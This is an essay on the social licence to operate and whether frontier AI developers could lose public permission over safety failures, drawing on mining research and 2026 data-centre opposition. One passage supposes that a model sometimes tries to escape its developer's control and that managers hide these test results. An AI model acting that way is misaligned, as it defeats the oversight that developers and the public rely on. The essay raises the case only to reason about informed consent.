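# Social licence and public trust in AI developers: whether a company can lose permission to operate over safety

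## What a social licence to operate is

A social licence to operate is the continuing acceptance that a company or project needs from the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. People give it informally, by tolerating or supporting what the company does, and they can take it back. Mining companies popularised the term in the late 1990s, and managers and researchers have since applied it to banking, forestry, energy and marine industries.

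Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also affect many people who never agreed to it. It is much less clear for these companies than for mines whether they need a social licence and whether they could lose one after a safety failure. Most research on social licence concerns mines, forests and gas fields, where the people affected live nearby and can block access to the site.

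### Legal and social permission

A legal licence is permission that a public authority issues under law, such as an environmental permit. A company can have a legal licence without a social licence. Suppose that a company has every permit it needs for a copper mine in the Andes, but residents of the valley below, who fear for their water, block the only access road with trucks, so that fuel cannot get in and ore cannot get out. Even if the law is on the company's side and the police clear the road, the residents can return the next morning.

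Joyce and Thomson (2000), in *Earning a Social Licence to Operate*, explained how a company in Peru could obtain a mining permit without anyone who lived near the mine taking part. Peruvian law at the time required a full environmental impact statement before a mine could receive its permit, but the rules on community input were ambiguous. The public hearings took place in the capital, Lima, and officials were required to announce them only in the government gazette.

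Joyce and Thomson advised companies to consult the community. By their definition, a social licence exists when people see a project as having society's broad acceptance, which neither the civil authorities nor the legal system can supply. A company also cannot award itself the licence by auditing its own practices, because the licence can "only come from the acceptance granted by your neighbors". Social conflict had already forced the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea to close in the late 1980s.

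A social licence comes in degrees and varies from one group to the next, unlike a permit, which a company either has or does not. Dare, Schirmer and Vanclay (2014) made this point about forestry in *Community engagement and social licence to operate*, which drew on 40 interviews in Tasmania and the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Twenty-five of the interviews were with forest managers, and the rest were with residents, officials, campaigners and others. In their view, a forest company needs many social licences, ranging from an understanding with a single neighbour to the tolerance of society at large. These can conflict, since a practice that suits one district may offend the wider public. Dissatisfied neighbours may also seek support by taking their complaint to a regional environmental group or to the agency that approves the company's operations.

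The interviews illustrate this view more than they test it. The view still fits AI better than a definition that starts from a company's neighbours, because a company with users on every continent has no obvious neighbours.

### Where the expression came from

Most accounts credit the expression to Jim Cooney, who in 1997 was director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. The company had reason to worry about public acceptance, because waste from one of its mines in the Philippines had poured into a river the year before. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney told a meeting in Washington that companies needed a legal licence from governments and an unwritten one that local communities could grant or withhold. A project without the unwritten licence risked conflict, delay or worse. Two months later the phrase came up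 at a World Bank meeting in Quito on mines and communities, where it appealed to people from industry, civil society and the communities.

Other writers credit Henson Moore, who used the expression in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996, a few months before Cooney. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, rejects both claims. Vanclay, a specialist in social impact assessment, had himself named Moore as the first user as recently as August 2024, in IAIA's *Social Licence to Operate*, a reading list for the International Association for Impact Assessment. But Moore had told him in 2018 that he did not invent the term and could not remember where he had picked it up. Vanclay then searched theses, speeches and newspaper archives, and found three people who had used the exact phrase earlier:

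- Florence Hamrick, in a doctoral thesis on education that her university accepted in May 1996, wrote that a broad social understanding of what colleges are for gives them something like a social licence.
- John Colligan, a director at Shell's exploration business, warned in a speech in June 1996 that a company's indirect costs could include the loss of its social licence.
- Don Argus, managing director of National Australia Bank, said in August 1996 that Australian banks had only a "tenuous hold" on theirs.

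Argus believed the licence consisted of the trust banks had built, their reputation, and whether people thought they added real value to communities. He was talking about an entire industry, and one with no mine sites for protesters to blockade. Executives were already using the term in this wider sense before Cooney gave his talk, so it would be wrong to treat the social licence as an idea about single mines that later writers extended to whole industries.

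All three used the phrase in passing, as if it were already in common use. Vanclay could not establish who coined it, but he has two leads. One is Tomorrow's Company, an inquiry into the future of British business that the Royal Society of Arts in London ran from 1993 to 1995. The phrase "licence to operate" appears 14 times in its final report, always without the word "social" and never with a definition. The inquiry's members used it to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a company's operations and conduct. They criticised "yesterday's companies" for still believing that the law adequately describes what the public will accept. In November 1996 a columnist for the *Investors Chronicle* cited the inquiry and added the word "social", perhaps by mistake.

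Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, had set out the idea in a paper of March 1993. He said a company's licence covered all the relationships it must handle to have the "room to manoeuvre" as an independent business. These included relationships with customers, employees, suppliers, investors, regulators, the government, the community and the green movement, a much broader group than the people living near a mine. He also warned that the behaviour of business as a whole would affect individual companies' licences, and that a dissatisfied community might turn to regulation. Goyder told Vanclay in 2025 that he got the idea from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of the oil company BP, who had described it as widely used in the extractive industries.

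Vanclay's other lead is Responsible Care, a voluntary code for chemical companies that began in Canada in the 1970s and that the American manufacturers' association adopted in 1988. Brad Gentry, one of the first academics to publish on the social licence, recalled chemical companies using the term as they tried to improve their standing with the people around their plants. Newspaper reports of the period partly support his recollection. The British chemical company ICI set up a community team on Teesside in 1991, and one of the team's stated aims was to "protect and develop licence to operate". In 1996 Simon de Bree, president of the European Chemical Industry Council, described the effects of a weak licence. Because the public saw the industry as dirty and dangerous, he said, chemical companies had trouble finding land, obtaining permits and using new technologies, and governments were readier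 to tax them.

We can only guess how the phrase got from these boardrooms to Cooney's talk, and some of the evidence is recollections more than thirty years old. The early users are easier to identify. Apart from Hamrick, nearly all were executives worried about risks to their own business, which is one reason critics think the idea serves industry.

### Four levels of acceptance

In 2011, Ian Thomson, Joyce's co-author on the Latin American paper, and Robert Boutilier, another consultant, turned the metaphor into a model. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition of a social licence as "the level of approval that an industry, organisation, or project realises from its stakeholders". Stakeholders are the people and groups with an interest in what the company does. The model has four levels of approval, and a company must meet a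 different requirement to reach each level above the lowest.

At the bottom level, people withhold the licence or have withdrawn it, as in the Andean example. To leave this level, the company needs legitimacy. Thomson and Boutilier meant this in the descriptive sense, in which a company is legitimate when people see it as rightful because it follows established local norms, whether laws or customs. Whether it really is rightful is a separate, normative question. The residents may clear the road if the company starts to respect local rules about land and water and deals with the people they regard as their representatives.

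The residents have now reached acceptance, which means only that they put up with the mine. To get further, the company needs credibility, meaning that people believe what it tells them. It might earn this by signing an agreement that sets out what each side will do, and then keeping to it. Residents who have seen the company keep its promises may come to approve of the mine, and would then be sorry to see it close.

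The last boundary is trust, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. Residents who trust the company no longer need to check every promise. Thomson and Boutilier called the level beyond this boundary psychological identification, where people feel like co-owners of the project and see its success as partly their own.

The levels came out of a study of how people's acceptance of a single mine changed over 15 years. In a book on the case, Boutilier and Thomson recount how the operator of the mine, San Cristóbal in Bolivia, earned its social licence, lost it and regained it. *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate* describes their first survey at the mine, in which representatives of local groups rated about two dozen statements on a five-point scale. The total score agreed with what people said about supporting or opposing the mine,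 but the parts of the scale meant to capture the separate levels did not build on one another as the model predicted. After further studies in Australia, Bolivia and Mexico, Boutilier and Thomson cut the list to 15 statements and returned to the original mine. This time a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that vary together, produced four factors in the expected cumulative order. The two also modified the model based on these factors.

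The ladder therefore passed its test only after its designers had rewritten the questionnaire, and they ran that test at the same mine that had suggested the levels. An independent test somewhere else would be more convincing. Vanclay goes further and regards the social licence as a metaphor that nobody should try to measure. That seems too strong, since without some measure a company could not tell that it was losing its licence until people blockaded the road. But he also usefully warns that a lack of protest does not show that people have granted a licence, even though protest does show that they have not.

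For safety failures, how a company loses levels of social licence matters more than how it gains them. If the levels are cumulative, a company that loses only trust falls from identification to approval, and people still let it operate. On this model, it loses its licence altogether when people stop seeing it as legitimate.

### What predicts acceptance

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, gave trust a more central place. They surveyed residents of an Australian mining region over time and used path analysis, a method for estimating how one measured factor affects another, either directly or through a third factor in between. Three things mattered:

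- the mine's negative impacts on social infrastructure, meaning the local services and facilities that residents share with an incoming workforce;
- the quality of residents' contact with company personnel;
- procedural fairness, or whether residents felt that company personnel had dealt with them fairly.

All three affected acceptance of the mine through trust. Residents who found their dealings with the company fair and pleasant trusted it more, and those who trusted it were more likely to accept the mine. Damage to local services lowered trust. Moffat and Zhang concluded that mining companies need to treat residents fairly and maintain good contact with them, as well as reduce the harm their operations do.

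This is hard to reconcile with a ladder on which trust matters only near the top. Part of the difference is that Thomson and Boutilier kept the word "trust" for a deep relationship that few companies achieve, whereas Moffat and Zhang asked whether people thought the company deserved to be trusted. Trust in this more ordinary sense may well be part of what the ladder calls legitimacy and credibility.

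The survey covers only one region, and its path analysis depends on the researchers' assumptions about which factor influences which. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already accept a mine may judge its staff more kindly. The survey also measures residents' attitudes, and residents can stop accepting a mine without doing anything to stop it.

### The argument about AI developers

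Three terms recur in the debate over AI. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

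The case for thinking that a frontier developer can lose its permission to operate over safety has four premises:

1. A developer depends on cooperation that others can withhold.
2. Safety failures destroy those people's trust in the developer.
3. Lost trust leads them to withhold their cooperation.
4. The loss falls on the company that failed.

If all four premises are true, a developer that fails on safety can do less without losing the cooperation it needs, and in the extreme case it can no longer operate. Research on mining and similar industries gives some reason to believe each premise and some reason to doubt it.

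People who can block a mine's road have power over the mine, but not everyone a company affects has such power. Boutilier argues in *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence* that whether a company needs a social licence depends on the balance of power between those who seek it and those who would grant it. Stuart and colleagues note that when poor, divided or marginalised communities reject a project, their rejection may have negligible effect. For AI, widespread public disapproval would therefore not be enough to establish the first premise, which also requires somebody to control something the developer cannot do without.

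Moffat and Zhang studied the everyday effects of mining and residents' everyday dealings with a company. Their finding makes it plausible that a safety failure such as an accident would damage trust, but the evidence is indirect because they did not study one.

Stuart and colleagues offer the most careful treatment of the step from lost trust to withheld cooperation. They combined existing accounts of the social licence into a single model of how an individual judges a company, and they kept that judgement separate from any action that follows. People may think badly of a company but suppress the thought or lack the means to act on it, in which case operations carry on as before. A project may also stop for reasons unrelated to its social licence. A shutdown after a scandal is therefore weak evidence of a lost licence unless somebody can show that people withdrew their cooperation because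 of the scandal.

The premise that the loss falls on the company that failed looks the weakest of the four, at least on the evidence from other industries. Goyder expected companies to suffer for the conduct of business in general, and Argus and de Bree both spoke of industries whose members shared one reputation. According to Stuart and colleagues, protest against one organisation can spread the loss by making stricter regulation of its whole industry politically attractive. Snashall and Genter (2017), in *Can a social licence to operate be regained once lost*, attributed a stalemate in the coal seam gas industry of New South Wales largely to the industry's loss of its social licence despite growing demand for its gas. They traced that loss to lost trust and to a process that people did not regard as fair. If AI developers share a licence in the same way, more careful competitors can bear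 part of the harm from a careless company's failures, which gives that company less reason to be careful.

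## Whose cooperation an AI developer needs

According to the first premise, a frontier developer depends on cooperation that others can withhold. Listing people with an interest in what AI companies do is easier than showing that any of them supply something a developer cannot do without and would stop supplying it over safety.

### How the idea reached AI

Management writers were among those who applied the idea of a social licence to AI. *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2021, uses the example of Clearview AI, which sold face-recognition software to police forces and businesses. Clearview had collected more than 3 billion images from social media and other websites without the permission of the people in them. After a newspaper exposed this in January 2020, Twitter, YouTube and Facebook demanded that it stop. Clearview later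 offered its software for tracing Covid-19 contacts, but the controversy put people off using it.

In 2022, the consulting firm BCG argued that companies need an economic licence from shareholders and executives as well as a legal and a social licence. For a company to have a social licence, people must see its AI as fair and transparent, believe that the AI's benefits at least match its drawbacks, and trust the company to take responsibility for the AI's decisions. Which groups must accept the AI depends on how it is used. The delivery company DHL needed only employees, trade unions and shareholders to accept a pallet-stacking system, but Tesla also needs drivers, governments and campaigners to accept its self-driving cars.

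The social licence BCG describes covers particular uses of AI. A frontier developer would also need acceptance for training a model, before anyone has used it.

More recent writers have applied the idea to data centres, where developers train and run their models. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, by DemNext, compares them with the mines of the 1990s. In a World Economic Forum article, *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes (2026) call local communities "stakeholders with leverage". They advise companies to offer transparency, stable electricity prices, careful use of water, jobs and better local infrastructure. None of these measures ensures that a company can control the models it trains.

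Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave a similar warning at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026. He said "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn scarce energy into tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) if they do not improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses (transcript in Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026).

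Nadella's condition is that AI should be useful, which is different from being safe. A company can meet either condition without the other. For example, a model that speeds up drug trials might also help somebody attack a power grid. Nadella's warning supports the first premise, because he runs a company that depends on data centres and thinks the public could take its permission away. But it is not evidence of whether the public would do so after a safety failure.

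### What a mine's neighbours can do

In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) estimated how much conflict with local communities can cost a mining company. They interviewed 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, and studied 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts between mining companies and communities. Several interviewees said that a mine that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build loses roughly $20 million for every week that conflict delays production. Public financial data from a Latin American mine show a similar loss. A nine-month delay during construction in 2010 added $750 million to its costs, or about $19 million a week.

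Opponents set up blockades in 25 of the 50 cases, and companies suspended or abandoned the project in 15. These figures don't show how often this happens in mining generally, because Franks and colleagues chose conflicts that were already serious. People died in 21 of the cases, so opposing a project can be very dangerous.

Neighbours were most likely to stop a project during feasibility studies or construction, when it was smaller and the company had spent less money on it. Once a mine earns revenue, both the company and the government have more reason to defend it. Companies can also plan for conflict without addressing its causes. One project's construction budget included a 50% margin to cover delays from disputes with the community.

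Some of the neighbours' power came from courts and governments. In 2010, after long protests, the government revoked the environmental permits for a bauxite mine in the Indian state of Orissa, and shares in the mine's owner, Vedanta, fell by around 10%. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine could go ahead only if the village councils supported it. All 12 councils rejected it, and Vedanta had to find ore elsewhere for the $1 billion refinery that the mine was meant to supply.

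An AI developer is less tied to one place than Vedanta, which could not move the bauxite it wanted to mine. The developer can build in another county or rent computing power from a company that already has a data centre. Its existing models will keep running at other sites while residents fight over a new one. A town that refuses a data centre therefore has much less power over an AI developer than a community that refuses a mine has over a mining company.

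### Seven groups and their powers

A developer also needs cooperation from people who live nowhere near its data centres. At least seven groups have something to withhold, though the speeds and costs below are rough judgements:

| Group | What it can withhold | How fast | Cost to the group | Can it single out one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centres | Acceptance of a new site, through protests, lawsuits and local votes | Months; works best before construction | Time and effort, and any jobs and tax revenue the site would bring | Only where they know who will use the site; general bans cover everyone |
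| Consumers | Subscriptions and use | Minutes | Low, if a rival product is as good | Yes |
| Business customers | Contracts and renewals | Weeks to years | Rewriting and retesting software | Yes |
| Staff | Labour and rare skills | Days for one person, longer for enough people to matter | Pay, shares and influence inside the company | Yes |
| Investors | New money | At the next funding round | Lost returns if the company does well | Yes |
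| Government buyers | Contracts | Weeks to years | Loss of a useful tool | Yes |
| Legislators | Legal permission to train or sell models | Usually months or years | Political opposition, including from the industry | Rarely; most laws cover a class of companies |

Consumers can act fastest, but they affect a large developer only if many of them leave, and each knows that cancelling her own subscription will make almost no difference. Users who pay nothing have even less to withhold.

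A business customer matters more to the developer and has more to lose by leaving. If it has built the developer's model into its own software, it cannot switch quickly. When it does switch, it will probably go to another AI developer rather than give up AI. The careless company then loses income to a competitor, as the fourth premise requires.

Staff are few and hard to replace, so a developer that lost enough of them at once would fall behind. But the people who resign over safety are likely to be those who care about it most, so the company may become less careful after they leave. Customers and staff both used their power in the boycotts and resignations of 2026.

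Investors may wait for other groups to act. Franks and colleagues report that Credit Suisse cut its valuation of an Australian energy company by 2.9% because local opposition might delay approval of a gas project. The bank was accounting for the cost of the delay and did not need to share the residents' objections. An investor in an AI company could likewise overlook a safety failure until customers or governments seemed likely to respond.

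Governments are both customers and lawmakers. A government department can drop a single developer, but it may not want to, because a model that is good at breaking into computers can be valuable to an intelligence agency even though it is dangerous for the public. Legislators can withhold the legal licence to operate, which makes them the most powerful group in the long run. But they usually write rules for a whole industry. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would bind careful and careless developers alike.

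### People who never chose AI

The general public has no contract with an AI developer and does not work for one. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public distrust of AI therefore puts no market pressure on companies. In their view, members of the public are "subject to AI" rather than users of it, and most cannot refuse it because it is built into other products and into decisions that organisations make about them. So they reject the common claim that companies must earn trust because people will otherwise refuse to adopt AI.

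A woman applying for a loan may not know that the bank uses AI to assess her application, and she is even less likely to know which company built the model. The developer will not notice even if she strongly distrusts AI.

Knowles and Richards start from a standard account in which trust has three stages, and they argue that the public gets into difficulty at every one:

- **Belief.** People judge whether an AI system deserves trust. The public lacks the expertise to do this and cannot keep watch on so many systems.
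- **Decision.** People decide whether to accept the risk. To do so they would have to understand what the risk is.
- **Action.** People use the system or refuse it. The public rarely has that choice.

Without the third stage, people cannot punish a company that behaves badly, so it has less reason to improve. Knowles and Richards conclude that people will have good reason to trust AI only when they can see a working system of regulation, with outside audits and officials who enforce the rules.

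If this objection is right, most of the people whom AI affects have nothing to withhold from the companies that build it, which is a serious problem for the first premise. The objection has weakened in one respect since 2021, because many people now use a chatbot from a company they can name and can switch to another, although this does not help the woman at the bank.

But the argument is about markets, and people can refuse in other ways. Many Americans who could not avoid AI have tried to keep AI data centres out of their towns.

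### Opposition to data centres

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Besides voicing opposition in polls, residents have blocked or delayed data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), from a research firm that tracks local opposition and sells reports on it, counted at least 75 such projects between January and March. They were worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell to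 45, worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). These project totals combine delays of a few months with permanent cancellations, so they exaggerate how much residents have stopped.

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By September, some governments were restricting data centres before anyone had proposed one (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

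On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). An opposition group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported. In Piqua, Ohio, voters also recalled three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, one of them the mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

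Public opposition can therefore affect AI companies even when the market gives people no choice, so a developer cannot safely ignore people who will never be its customers. This does not contradict Knowles and Richards, who wanted political control of AI.

### The pause in Texas

In Texas, the opposition reached the state level. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the power grid and halted approvals until it was complete, according to *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

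In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. The state had resumed issuing them by 16 November, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

Public opposition probably explains only part of the pause. Democrats and Republicans had fought data centres across the state all year, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. But ERCOT also faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. That is about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has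 ever met. Even without public opposition, a governor might have wanted to know which of those projects were real.

The Texas permit pause applied to every large data centre and to cryptocurrency mines, so a better safety record could not have exempted an AI developer. When permits resumed, one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre that local activists had protested against, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

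It is also unclear how much the wider opposition has hurt AI companies. Tom's Hardware expected the largest cloud companies to invest $745 billion in 2026 regardless. In November, its *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed three developments with a total capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. It is uncertain where these figures come from, and they are hard to reconcile with 75 blocked or delayed projects in a single quarter, although opponents can delay a project without a formal ban.

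Some developers may even benefit from limits on new data centres. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so residents near data centres, like those near mines, have the most power before construction starts. The National Law Review says that limits on new sites seem to be making existing and fully approved sites more valuable. A developer that has already secured its computing power could gain from a ban that holds back a competitor, even if the competitor is more careful.

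### What the opponents object to

Most opposition to local data centres has little to do with AI safety. When Gallup asked opponents in April why they objected to one in their area, half mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five worried about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself, and some of those may be about jobs rather than safety.

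The election campaigns were similar. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, who directs the institute for civics and public policy at Ohio Northern University, attributed the Ohio results to electricity bills, grid reliability and a demand for local control. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Angela Huffman, who organised opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, objected to tax incentives for developers and to how little say residents had, but said she did not oppose AI in general.

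A company can meet most of these objections without changing its models. It can pay for new power lines, generate its own electricity or use less water. Several large technology companies have signed a pledge to protect other customers from higher electricity bills. Residents whose bills had stayed the same might not object even if a developer's model caused a serious accident.

Residents' groups could still take up AI safety later. They are active in nearly every state and have learned how to win votes, so people alarmed by an AI accident could turn to them. But the groups would find it hard to target the developer responsible, because the company that wants the land is often not the one that trains the model. In Upper Sandusky, the disputed project was Smartland Energy's plan to build a gas plant and sell the electricity to a data centre next door. Smartland was not going to build or run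 the data centre and had only a potential customer for the site. When nearly 77% of voters chose to ban data centres from the city, no AI company had yet arrived whose safety record they could judge.

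## Public acceptance and rightful permission

The voters of Upper Sandusky refused to have data centres. If they had let one through out of indifference, the company could have built it without trouble, but their indifference would not have shown that it had a right to. The word "licence" makes this easy to miss, because a driving licence gives its holder permission to drive, whereas a company may have a social licence only in the sense that its neighbours have given up complaining.

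### Tolerance, approval and entitlement

People may approve of a company, or they may tolerate one they dislike, such as the only airline that flies to their town. Both are attitudes, and Thomson and Boutilier's levels of social licence measure only attitudes. Whether a company is entitled to act is a moral question that opinion alone cannot answer.

Suppose a paper mill employs most of a town and empties its waste into a river that the next town drinks from. The mill's own town may strongly support it, but that town has no right to let the mill pollute the next town's water. Now suppose a town is furious about a refugee hostel that harms nobody. The town's anger makes the hostel hard to run, but it does not make running it wrong.

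In *The Social Licence to Operate*, Breakey (2023) describes how people came to confuse acceptance with entitlement. Cooney was describing a practical risk when he said that mining companies needed a social licence, but over the following decades the licence came to seem more like a moral requirement. In the collection that Breakey's chapter introduces, the philosopher Tim Dare challenges that assumption. He thinks a community's acceptance should count for something but cannot settle whether anyone ought to approve a practice. The cases of the mill and the hostel both suggest he is right.

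### What would make permission rightful

If acceptance is not enough, a company needs something more, and scholars disagree about what.

According to Stuart and colleagues, many writers on social licence stress free, prior and informed consent, which is the right of Indigenous peoples and other affected communities to agree to a project or refuse it. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before work starts, and "informed" means knowing what the project will do. Requiring this consent would protect the town downstream from the mill, but it works best when a community is small enough for everyone to be asked. Nobody can ask eight billion people about an AI model, and if each of them had a veto, no company could do anything risky, including flying aeroplanes over people's houses.

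Others add a standard that the project must meet. Breakey puts Melé and Armengou (2016) in this group and gives sustainable development as an example. If a licence depends on the standard, a project that fails it has no licence, even if its neighbours support it. Somebody must then judge whether the project passes, and the company will want to make that judgement itself.

Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *The Social Contract for AI*, combine public acceptance with rightful permission. They think a social contract for AI arises when enough people in society agree to adopt it. That agreement requires a purpose people accept, a safe and responsible method, a level of risk people know about, and a beneficial outcome. They accept some risk, since demanding none would rule out almost any technology, but they object to companies introducing AI by stealth. They recommend public consultations to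 work out who benefits, but do not say how much agreement is enough.

None of these accounts is complete, but together they suggest a reasonable test of rightful permission. The people who bear a risk, or somebody with a good claim to speak for them, must know about it and be able to say no. The company must also be taking proper care, whatever people think of the company.

### Shield, weapon or tool

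The idea of a social licence can be useful to companies. Breakey notes that because nobody agrees on what the licence requires, an industry can claim to have one by pointing to a certificate and a recent town hall meeting. This may help it avoid regulation or avoid giving residents a legal right to refuse. Stuart and colleagues cite Owen and Kemp (2013), among others, on companies that make unjustified claims to a licence so that controversial actions look legitimate. They also describe companies that treat the licence as a purely local matter because local complaints are easier to control.

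Executives who take social licence seriously may still ask only how much misconduct people will tolerate before they protest or demand regulation. Breakey criticises this narrow version of the idea, in which a company does not need anyone's approval and only has to avoid visibly losing its licence, and only where the loss would hurt the business. This criticism is hard to answer because the usual business case for a social licence relies on the same calculation. Blockades cost a mine money, for example, but hiring guards may be a cheaper way to prevent them than behaving better.

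Companies also object to how activists use the idea of social licence. Breakey points out that communities can be fickle, badly informed or selfish, and that a loud minority may claim to speak for them. Opponents who have made up their minds don't have to consider new evidence. A company that hired people and invested money because it had a lawful permit can fairly feel cheated when public opinion changes. New industries are especially vulnerable, because people accept older ones partly out of habit. Some of the hostility to AI companies may therefore have little to do with how they behave.

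Breakey concludes that activists can use the idea of a social licence against an industry, that the industry can use it to defend itself, and that it can be an empty buzzword or a useful ethical tool, sometimes all in the same dispute.

The best reason to keep the idea of social licence is that permits can leave people out, as Peru's did with the neighbours of a mine. Breakey adds that regulators can be corrupt or too close to an industry, and that rich companies have better access to the law than scattered citizens. Those citizens can use the language of social licence to say that a lawful project wrongs them. Breakey thinks that when enough of them do, an elected government has a duty at least to look harder at the industry's standards and performance. The duty should be this modest because the complaints may prove justified, as with a poisoned river, or unfounded, as with a harmless hostel.

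In the same collection, Ghori and Yasin apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human giving the order. Gaps in existing law allow companies to develop dangerous weapons of this kind. Ghori and Yasin want lawmakers to work out what the public will accept and legislate accordingly. Where lawmakers have not done so, campaigners can say which weapons lack a social licence and press for laws against them.

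### Three developers

An AI developer could realistically have a billion users while most other people distrust it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Americans have lost confidence in both technology executives and the federal government.

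The users have given this developer a licence of a sort, although some of them may use the product only because an employer insists. That is enough for answering their questions, since an adult who wants help with a letter does not need permission from people who dislike chatbots. But it does not cover the danger to other people when, for example, the same model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Only the people at risk, or a legislature they elect, could agree to that danger. Many Americans would not trust the legislature either, but at least they can vote it out.

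Suppose a popular developer's tests show that a new model sometimes tries to escape the company's control, and managers keep the results quiet. People like the company and nobody objects, so its social licence is excellent in the descriptive sense. As Stuart and colleagues explain, people judge a company on the information they have, not on objective truth. But if a licence requires informed consent, the company has no licence to impose this risk, just as a patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to a danger that the surgeon concealed.

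The public can give a developer a real licence only if the developer first tells people about the risk. A developer that hid results showing a risk might reply that people would have agreed anyway, and this could be true. But a surgeon who hides the risks of an operation takes the decision away from the patient, even if she would have gone ahead. A company that was sure people would agree would also have had little reason to hide the results, but an executive who cares only about keeping the licence has every reason to hide them for as long as possible.

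A developer whose AI carries a small chance of catastrophe imposes that risk on people in countries where it has no customers, such as a farmer in Chad who has never used a computer. Some people who build AI think the chance is not small. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that month that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would not be "remotely acceptable" (quoted in Savage Minds' *Waffling at the UN*). A 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

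A company that worries only about disruption can ignore a farmer who cannot cancel a subscription, block a road or vote in an American election. His silence does not show that he accepts the risk, since he may never have heard of the company.

It is also unclear who could have agreed on the farmer's behalf. The developer's customers could not, and the American government does not answer to him. His own government could, if it were asked. Airlines also put strangers at risk without asking them, but the danger to people on the ground is tiny, governments have agreed rules for it, and victims' families can claim compensation. AI may one day cure diseases the farmer suffers from, but somebody else has decided for him that the gamble is worth taking. The developer has no licence from the farmer, and no existing institution has an obvious right to grant one for the whole world.

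### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a new citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies bring together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, to hear evidence, discuss a question and recommend an answer.

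The essay appeared on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that this agreement will not stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

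Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory problem based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. If any of them leaves to chase a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so he leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

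If AI is a stag hunt, the players will slow down without being forced if they are assured that the others are slowing down too. According to Landemore and Tang, this assurance requires a way to check and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports will not reassure a rival government.

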